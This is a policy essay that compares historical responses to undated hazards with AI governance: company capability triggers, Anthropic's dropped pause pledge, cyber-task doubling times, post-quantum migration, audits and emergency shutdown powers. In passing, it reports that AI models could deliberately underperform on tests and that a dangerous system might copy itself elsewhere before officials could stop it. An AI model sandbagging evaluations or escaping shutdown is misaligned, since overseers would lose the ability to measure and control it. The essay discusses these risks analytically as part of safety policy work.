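In 1898, twenty years after commercial asbestos mining started, British factory inspectors named asbestos as one of the four most serious dusts of the year and reported that it had already injured workers' lungs, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). In 1906, French inspectors reported 16 deaths during the first five years of an asbestos textile factory. That same year, a doctor named Murray told a British government inquiry about a victim of the dust, but said he had heard that factories were now taking "considerable trouble" to keep workers from inhaling it (The Independent).

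The inspectors could not say when an exposed worker would fall ill. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, develops over years, and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. A factory could therefore look safe for much of a worker's career.

Nobody studied British asbestos workers comprehensively until 1928. Edward Merewether and Charles Price then found asbestosis in 80% of those with more than 20 years in the industry. The official *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* said that most of the industry could be ventilated without serious difficulty, but that textile factories would need "a good deal of experimental work". Britain introduced regulations in 1931.

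Whether the government was slow depends on when it should have known about the threat. Bartrip's *Too little, too late* contrasts two views. The conventional view is that people recognised the threat in the mid to late 1920s, which would make the delay a few years. Morris Greenberg and others argue that inspectors had identified it before 1900, which would make the delay more than thirty years.

The 1931 rules covered factories that made asbestos goods but left out most of the people who installed them in ships and buildings. Manufacturers opposed wider controls, and asbestos was hard to give up because it was cheap and protected people from fire. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999, but the bans could not help people who had already been exposed. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47, after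 breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital.

### The southern California uplift

In February 1976 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced that a large area of land near Los Angeles had risen. The uplift, which newspapers called the Palmdale Bulge, might be a sign of a coming earthquake, but the USGS could not say when one would come. Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, followed what people did for the next three years. They interviewed 1,450 adults in Los Angeles County in early 1977 and held four more rounds of interviews by the end of 1978.

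A year after the announcement, 43% of people had heard of the uplift and understood that it might mean an earthquake. Only 25% also expected damage where they lived. Many homes had a torch, a battery radio and a first aid kit, which are useful even without an earthquake, but few had stored food or water. Newspapers and broadcasters gave households little advice for the first ten months, because no organisation was responsible for preparing any.

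The researchers found another reason for inaction by chance, when they interviewed people after a moderate earthquake on New Year's Day 1979. Many interviewees had taken the earlier announcements as preliminary and assumed that officials would give a second, short-term warning when it was time to act. Scientists and officials generally had not assumed this.

The same population heard two dated warnings in 1976. In April James Whitcomb, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology, cautiously predicted a damaging earthquake within a year, but he later withdrew the prediction. Henry Minturn, who falsely claimed to be a seismologist, predicted an earthquake on 20 December. Minturn's forecast got more attention than Whitcomb's prediction or the uplift, but interest in it collapsed soon afterwards. By late 1978 people no longer mentioned Whitcomb's prediction, while awareness of the uplift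 had held steady for most of the period. Turner and colleagues suggest that the lack of a date helped keep the uplift in the news, because no day came when reporters could declare the story over. The uplift also kept changing shape, which gave them something new to report.

Waiting made people feel less urgency but did not make them cynical. At the end of 1978, two in five took the uplift as seriously as before, and the rest split about evenly between taking it more and less seriously. Between 65% and 83% wanted more coverage of preparedness and scientific prediction, depending on the topic, and at most 3% wanted less.

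The hardest fight was over old brick buildings likely to collapse. In the surveys, 41% of people wanted to close them until they were safe, and another 47% wanted warning signs on them. Apartment owners organised against the city's plans. They saw an earthquake as one of several possible harms, but the repair bills were certain. In early 1977 the Los Angeles council dropped the proposed signs and put off a decision for two years. In January 1981 it ordered owners to strengthen or demolish the buildings within three years of being notified, with long extensions for some. The uplift helped supporters make their case, but officials had started work on the law after an earthquake in 1971.

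The great earthquake did not follow, and some geophysicists later argued that surveying errors had produced much of the apparent uplift. The building law proved useful anyway. By 1994, when an earthquake on a different fault struck the Northridge district, owners had strengthened or demolished most of the city's dangerous buildings.

### Mammoth Lakes and its scenic escape road

Mammoth Lakes is a Californian ski resort beside Long Valley, a huge volcanic crater. In May 1982, after two years of earthquakes and rising ground, the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three levels of warning. The Napa Valley Register reported that the scientists saw no danger of an immediate eruption, thought one could happen "in the near future", and considered it quite possible that none would occur. Residents first heard about the notice from a newspaper because the state and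 federal governments were still going through their procedures for announcing it.

People in Mammoth Lakes were furious about the 1982 volcano warning. The Los Angeles Times article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022) describes threatening messages left in scientists' cars and hotel signs telling geologists they were not welcome. Estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by up to half, dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and about 40% of residents were said to have left within two years.

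The warning was probably not the only cause of the slump. Sports Illustrated's *A Man and His Mountain* (1985) reports that it snowed on all but one weekend in January and February 1983, which kept tens of thousands of skiers away. Earthquakes also continued, and a large swarm in January 1983 brought the USGS close to raising its warning to the second level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*.

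The USGS withdrew the notice in 1984. *Mammoth Lakes Faces a New Era*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes "frenzied lobbying by residents and developers" before senior officials said the threat was overstated. The ground had also become much quieter by then, so the officials had both scientific and political reasons to lower the warning.

The town of Mammoth Lakes got one lasting precaution, a second road out. An eruption could have cut the only paved road, as the geology blog Geotripper (2022) explains, and within a few years the town had another. Officials first called it an emergency evacuation route. California Curated's *Exploring the Long Valley Caldera, California's Ancient Supervolcano* reports that they renamed it the Mammoth Scenic Loop after businesses and residents complained that the original name scared people away.

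The road is a sensible purchase even without a date for the next eruption. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Appendix A. History of Volcanism in the Long Valley Region* estimates the chance of an eruption somewhere along the nearby volcanic chain at about one in 200 each year, based on some 20 small eruptions in 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance is about 5% over ten years and 18% over forty, and a road lasts that long with maintenance. The scientists were less willing to estimate the probability that a particular episode of unrest would lead to an eruption. *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, 2002) gives no probability of eruption for any alert level, because nobody had recorded what happened before the earlier eruptions.

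David Hill, who led the monitoring, spent years visiting the town with pamphlets and talks, and residents took more than a decade to accept that the hazard was real. Accepting the hazard still did not mean preparing for it. Lindell, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-hazard perceptions at Long Valley Caldera, California, USA*, surveyed 229 households and found that the only predictor of how well people had prepared was whether they thought the precautions would work.

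### What the quick responses had in common

Each lag in the table runs from the first public warning.

| Hazard | First warning and its timing | First precaution | First binding rule | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974; gases last 40 to 150 years, no date for harm | Johnson Wax gives up CFCs: 1 year | National bans on CFC sprays: under 4 years; treaty signed: 13 years | Cheap propellants, then new refrigerants and wider alarm |
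| Recombinant DNA | 1973; none | Moratorium: 10 months | NIH grant conditions: under 3 years | Warners controlled the experiments |
| Asbestos | 1898; none, harm already under way | Some dust control in factories: by 1906, 8 years | Factory regulations: 33 years; full British ban: 101 years | The 1928 study, then cancer deaths |
| California uplift | 1976; none | Some household preparation: about 1 year | Law on old buildings: 5 years | An earthquake in 1971 had already started the work |
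| Mammoth Lakes | 1982; "near future" | Emergency plans and escape road: within a few years | None | A local precaution that was useful in any year |

None of these warnings gave a date for the harm, so the missing date cannot explain why biologists acted within a year while asbestos regulators took decades. The burden of the precaution, and who bore it, explains more. Biologists gave up some of their own time, and spray makers switched to a gas that was often cheaper. But owners of old buildings in Los Angeles faced large bills to protect other people, and they fought the precautions for years.

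Ozone is the most useful case because the same warning produced both a quick and a slow response. Governments banned CFC sprays within four years but took thirteen to agree on cuts that also covered refrigerators. The evidence improved in between, but so did the prospects for substitutes. DuPont stopped searching for substitutes around 1980, which suggests that a government may have to threaten regulation before a cheap one appears.

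Having few companies to deal with helps only if they can switch to another product. A handful of firms made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the replacements. A few firms also dominated British asbestos manufacturing, but their product was the mineral itself, and thousands of builders and shipyards used it.

### How far AI resembles each case

The closest match is recombinant DNA, because the biologists who warned about it also worked on it, just as many of the people who warn about AI also build it. Berg and his colleagues stopped before anyone had made a dangerous organism, and scientists used the time to design safer laboratories and weaker bacteria. This counts against Dario Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because no dangerous models existed to study. But the biologists could name the experiments to avoid, which is harder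 when a general-purpose model gains a dangerous ability as a side effect of training. They were also not competing for billions of dollars, and no funder has the influence over leading AI laboratories that NIH had over biology laboratories.

AI resembles the ozone problem in having few producers, most of them in two countries, and in needing an international agreement. But AI as a whole has no cheap substitute, because customers pay for the same general ability that worries the people giving the warnings. Some practices in AI development are easier to give up, as CFC spray cans were. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI gave up live internet access during its most advanced training and continued training without it. Governments may find such practices much easier to restrict than the systems themselves.

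Asbestos resembles AI mainly in that it was useful and spread through the economy while its makers held much of the evidence about it. Removing it later cost far more than leaving it out would have, and the same could be true of AI agents that run banks or power grids. The comparison is poor for a sudden loss of control, because inspectors would not have thirty years of evidence to study, as they did with the medical records on asbestos.

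The public is in a similar position on AI to Los Angeles residents in 1976. People have heard that something terrible may happen but don't know when, and they may be assuming that somebody will tell them when to act. That assumption was wrong for earthquakes. It could also be wrong for AI, since Britain's AI Security Institute warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process has begun.

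Mammoth Lakes had a reason to dislike volcano warnings because its economy depended on people not being afraid. Countries that rely on AI investment have a similar reason to dislike AI warnings, though these can also attract investors, which volcano warnings don't. The renaming of the town's escape road as a scenic route partly resembles what happened in Britain, where the government dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name but kept the institute's research on human control.

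### Correcting for the warnings people forget

The ozone and asbestos warnings are famous partly because they were right. Someone who studies only such cases will conclude that governments should always act early. The opposite error is also possible. When a precaution works, no disaster happens, so people may later decide that the danger was imaginary. A fair test would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were right.

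The European Environment Agency, an official body of the European Union, ran into the problem with its reports called *Late lessons from early warnings*. All the case studies in the first volume, published in 2001, were hazards that governments had acted on too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions. They accepted 4 of them:

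- the US government's decision to have more maize planted in 1971, for fear that a crop disease would return
- a 1977 US rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- US officials' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs

A review of 88 possible false alarms counted a case only if regulators had taken mandatory action and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no regulator had acted, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

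Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, supports this less strongly than it seems to. It is the share of critics' complaints that passed a strict test, not the share of all precautions that proved unnecessary. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the share could rise to more than a third. The test also ignores harm from the warning itself. Mammoth Lakes would not count as a false alarm, however many businesses closed, because no regulator had restricted anything.

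Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more basic objection to the earlier paper behind the count. He thought its criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. For instance, the paper treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms.

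The Scientific Alliance, writing on Cambridge Network, called the 2013 report highly political and objected that it left the question open on genetically modified crops and mobile phones. It also complained that the report treated the danger of the MMR vaccine as unsettled. That complaint is unfair, because the chapter says that reviews found no support for a link with autism and lists the case among alarms that led to no regulation. The alarm still did harm, because some parents refused the vaccine and left their children exposed to dangerous diseases.

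The swine flu campaign shows that a precaution can be unnecessary in hindsight and still reasonable when officials chose it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Some scientists also believed major flu epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so they expected another before the end of the decade. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

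The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and caused $3.9 billion in financial losses. If vaccination would prevent half of a similar financial loss, the campaign was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. But the vaccine had risks, and the campaign led to some deaths. The pandemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the campaign ended.

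One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the disease control agency and some colleagues rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long once people started falling ill. Their worry was reasonable, since the 1957 outbreak had come earlier than expected and most of the vaccine had arrived too late. But storing the vaccine would have kept most of the benefit of early preparation and avoided the injuries, if doctors could have delivered it in time.

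## What can stand in for a date?

Without a date for the harm, governments and companies can still promise to act when AI systems gain a certain ability, set a deadline for finishing the protective work, or run inspections and searches continuously. Promises tied to abilities have proved easy to drop, and Anthropic removed the best-known one in February 2026. Deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption have held up better, and the US government has made its own about five years earlier. Much depends on whether the people burdened by a measure can also cancel it.

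### How a company threshold works

A *trigger* is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act. AI companies build triggers into *if-then commitments*: if a model gains a stated dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain the ability, as long as someone tests for it often enough to notice. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

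In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general instruction. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. If the model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

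One reason for OpenAI's August 2026 pause was the possibility that Astra would reach the threshold. On 1 September the company said that Astra had reached it and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

The trigger therefore contributed to a pause and a restricted release, which is more than most general warnings have achieved. But OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model and judged its own safeguards while preparing to sell shares to the public. The 2025 edition also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said publicly that it was doing so.

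### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's protections to a new model without having to pause. Anthropic removed the promise, which it had never used, in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

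The main reason was competition. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall (Gulf News). Anthropic (2026) promised more openness about its decisions when it announced the new version, and the policy now commits it to publishing regular risk reports. *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

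Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the impression came from Anthropic's staff, who had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

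Karnofsky is right that the text contained exceptions, but the commenter's complaint is that people who decided to work for Anthropic, or to trust it, may have relied on what its employees said instead. They now have little way to tell which of the new promises Anthropic would keep under the same pressure. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever certain named rivals accepted the same threshold. That would have addressed its objection about competitors and kept a condition that outsiders could check.

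California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them rewrite a framework if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, although it had been in effect for almost two months.

### Turning a doubling time into a trigger

A government could set its own trigger, using measurements its officials already make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete without human direction. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and the institute then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute treats eight months as an upper bound,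 and the doubling time has since fallen below five months.

Suppose officials decide that models become unacceptably dangerous when they can complete 40-hour cyber tasks, and that a precaution takes 12 months to set up. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> while they work. They should therefore start when it reaches

40 / 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> hours

| Doubling time | Start work when models can complete tasks of |
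|---|---|
| 8 months | 14 hours |
| 5 months | 7.6 hours |
| 4 months | 5 hours |

If officials set the trigger at 14 hours and progress then sped up to a doubling every five months, models would go from 14 hours to 40 in seven and a half months, and the precaution would be ready four and a half months late. A trigger for a fast-moving technology therefore needs a margin for acceleration, or a rule that lowers the threshold when the doubling time falls.

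The 40-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. The institute tells readers not to treat its trends as a forecast and says it may underestimate what models can do at their best. Results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success rates on one programming test by almost 40%, so a trigger has to specify which scaffold the testers use. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do worse on it. The institute found that some models could underperform when told to, but it saw no sign of them doing so unprompted. It covered only models released before November 2025.

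A response also has to be quick. Freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading ones, according to figures the institute cites, so once a leading company's model crosses a threshold, a government might have only that long before anyone can download something similar.

The institute can report this measure to the prime minister, as it did in November, but British law does not require anyone to act on it, whatever level it reaches. A minister who wanted to make the threshold harder to ignore could ask Parliament to write it into law, along with the action that must follow, though a later majority could repeal that law.

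### Mosca's inequality

Engineers are replacing much of the world's encryption because of a hazard that has no date. The encryption used by banks, websites and governments relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, and nobody can say for certain when someone will, as CyberScoop notes.

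Waiting for the machine would be a mistake, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo in Canada reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Let *x* be how long the information must stay secret, *y* how long it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* how long it will be before an attacker has the machine. There is a problem if

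*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old encryption, five years from now, must stay secret for another ten years, so the hospital is safe only if a machine that can break that encryption is more than 15 years away. If the hospital thinks there is a serious chance of the machine arriving sooner, it should start replacing its encryption now.

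If the chance of the machine arriving is a constant 3% a year, for example, the chance that it comes within 15 years is 36% (1 − exp(−0.03 × 15)). If the hospital could finish in one year instead of five, the period would shrink to 11 years and the chance to 28%. The chance could not fall below 26%, because somebody may already have copied records that must stay secret for another ten years.

For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, *x* is close to zero because an attacker gains little by forging a signature that nobody accepts any more. Only *y* matters, and it can be very long for equipment with the signature check built into its chips. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that such devices may need costly replacement, which is a reason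 to buy quantum-resistant ones from the start.

### The official migration dates

The replacement is *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for it in August 2024. Organisations have set themselves very different deadlines for adopting it.

| Organisation or system | Deadline | Who can change it |
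|---|---|---|
| Most important US federal systems, outside national security | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | The president |
| US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 | The federal government |
| Large British organisations | Plan by 2028, finish by 2035 | Advice, so each organisation decides |
| Google | 2029 | Google |
| Cloudflare | 2027 | Cloudflare |
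| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Each company |

The first row comes from President Trump's order of 22 June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The earlier American target was 2035. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) links the change to new research on the resources and cost of building the machine. Such estimates have fallen since 2019, when Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney put the number at fewer than one million.

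Trump could shorten the deadline without knowing when the machine would arrive, because he only needed a reason to think it might come sooner than officials had assumed. The order also breaks the work into steps that people can check long before 2030. Each agency had 30 days to name someone responsible, and the president's budget office had 90 days to tell agencies to draw up plans. The White House released the budget office's memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the same month.

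The 2030 deadline falls almost two years after Trump's term ends, so a successor will have to enforce it. The order depends on funding from Congress and gives outsiders no right to sue if an agency is late. The purchasing rule is probably harder to evade, because a supplier that ignores it loses the sale at once.

Post-quantum encryption has spread fastest where users had to do nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, already use it for the data. Browser makers could switch it on in an update. Only 18% of origin servers, the computers where websites are kept, support it. The gas in spray cans was also replaced quickly where a cheap substitute was ready.

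### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AI has now given people another reason to hurry. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two AI-assisted attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. More serious results followed in the autumn. The companies announced two separate sets of findings within a week, so they are easy to confuse.

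On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical method by which a quantum computer might attack the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the method posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are secret and concern older encryption. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

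The US government had already given two different impressions on 2 December. The NSA told operators of national security systems to start moving immediately, and called the AI discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a statement with two other federal bodies, it said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports both messages.

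Both messages can be true. The NSA told operators of sensitive systems to start a job that takes years, while the joint statement told everyone else that their bank accounts were safe that week. But neither said when the danger would arrive, and the NSA used "immediate" to describe the work, while the joint statement used it to describe the threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security specialists struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

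Officials had gone further in private, where the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and restrict future work to a small team coordinating with the agency, *The New York Times* reported. The latest account, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026), reported that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all of the companies had paused. AFP took their statement as a sign that they were still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

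The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, presumably because these could help attackers. The public warning therefore had no date and hardly any evidence, but some companies still acted on it within days. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 the day after the NSA's advice. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027.

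Guidance helps explain the speed, because the warning specified exactly what organisations should install and the standards had been ready for more than two years. The quickest companies also had the most expertise, and two of them had found the weaknesses, so a hospital or water company will probably take longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

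Mosca's inequality still works if *z* is the time until any successful attack, with or without a quantum computer. If AI adds 2 percentage points to the 3% annual risk in the hospital example, the chance of an attack within 15 years rises from 36% to 53%. Finishing the migration in one year instead of five would lower it to 42%, a reduction of about 11 percentage points, compared with 8 without the added risk from AI.

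Anthropic's work on the new standards complicates this, because the replacement might need replacing too. The NSA therefore also wants *cryptographic agility*, which means that engineers can change a system's encryption without buying new equipment.

### Audits and incident reports

An outside audit can take place every year without a forecast of harm. Under the White House accord, six AI companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, but the arrangement is voluntary. According to CBS News, Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. American law therefore requires independent accountants to check its finances every year, but no federal law requires a similar check of its safety claims.

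Financial auditing also shows how a permanent check can fail. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect auditors. An AI company that chooses its own evaluators, pays them and controls what they can see has similar influence over them.

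Incident reports can reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an unclear instruction while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government opened a confidential reporting system that NASA runs and pilots still use. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional error can usually avoid a penalty.

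SB 53's duty to report serious AI incidents within 15 days has a similar purpose, and a company cannot drop it because a report is embarrassing. But companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face. Congress could also override the California law, as the Trump administration has urged.

### Emergency powers

The Progressive argues that legislators should prepare emergency laws in advance, so that a government could shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins instead of debating for weeks. Such a power imposes little burden until a government uses it. It is useful only if officials can recognise the emergency while there is still time to stop the system, which may not be possible if the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

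Officials may also hesitate. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft at once, but after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, it waited until 13 March, two days after China had grounded the model. Grounding the model hurt a major American manufacturer, and a government that depends on a few AI companies for economic growth would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

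The US government already seems to use an informal version of this power. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". This lets officials respond quickly, but they can also stop whenever a company complains strongly enough, without anyone outside knowing.

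Gulf News reports that Stuart Russell prefers licensing, like that used in aviation and medicine. The developer would have to show that a system is safe before going ahead, so the government would not have to spot an emergency in time. Russell also thinks governments may not agree to this until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

### The asteroid search

Astronomers know that a large asteroid will eventually hit the Earth unless someone deflects it, but not when. In 1998 NASA took on a ten-year goal of finding at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. It reached the goal by 2011. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres, which could destroy a large city, by the end of 2020.

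Asteroid searches gradually replace an undated hazard with dated ones. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate where it will be for the next century. In February 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%, and within about a week further observations had reduced it almost to zero. AI tests cannot date hazards this way, because no law of physics connects what a model does today to what its successors will do in 2032.

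NASA missed the 2020 deadline, having found only about 40% of the 140-metre asteroids. Congress had set the target without paying for the space telescope that the search needed. In 2022 NASA delayed that telescope from 2026 to 2028 to free money for other missions, although the target still stood and nobody had argued that asteroids had become less dangerous.
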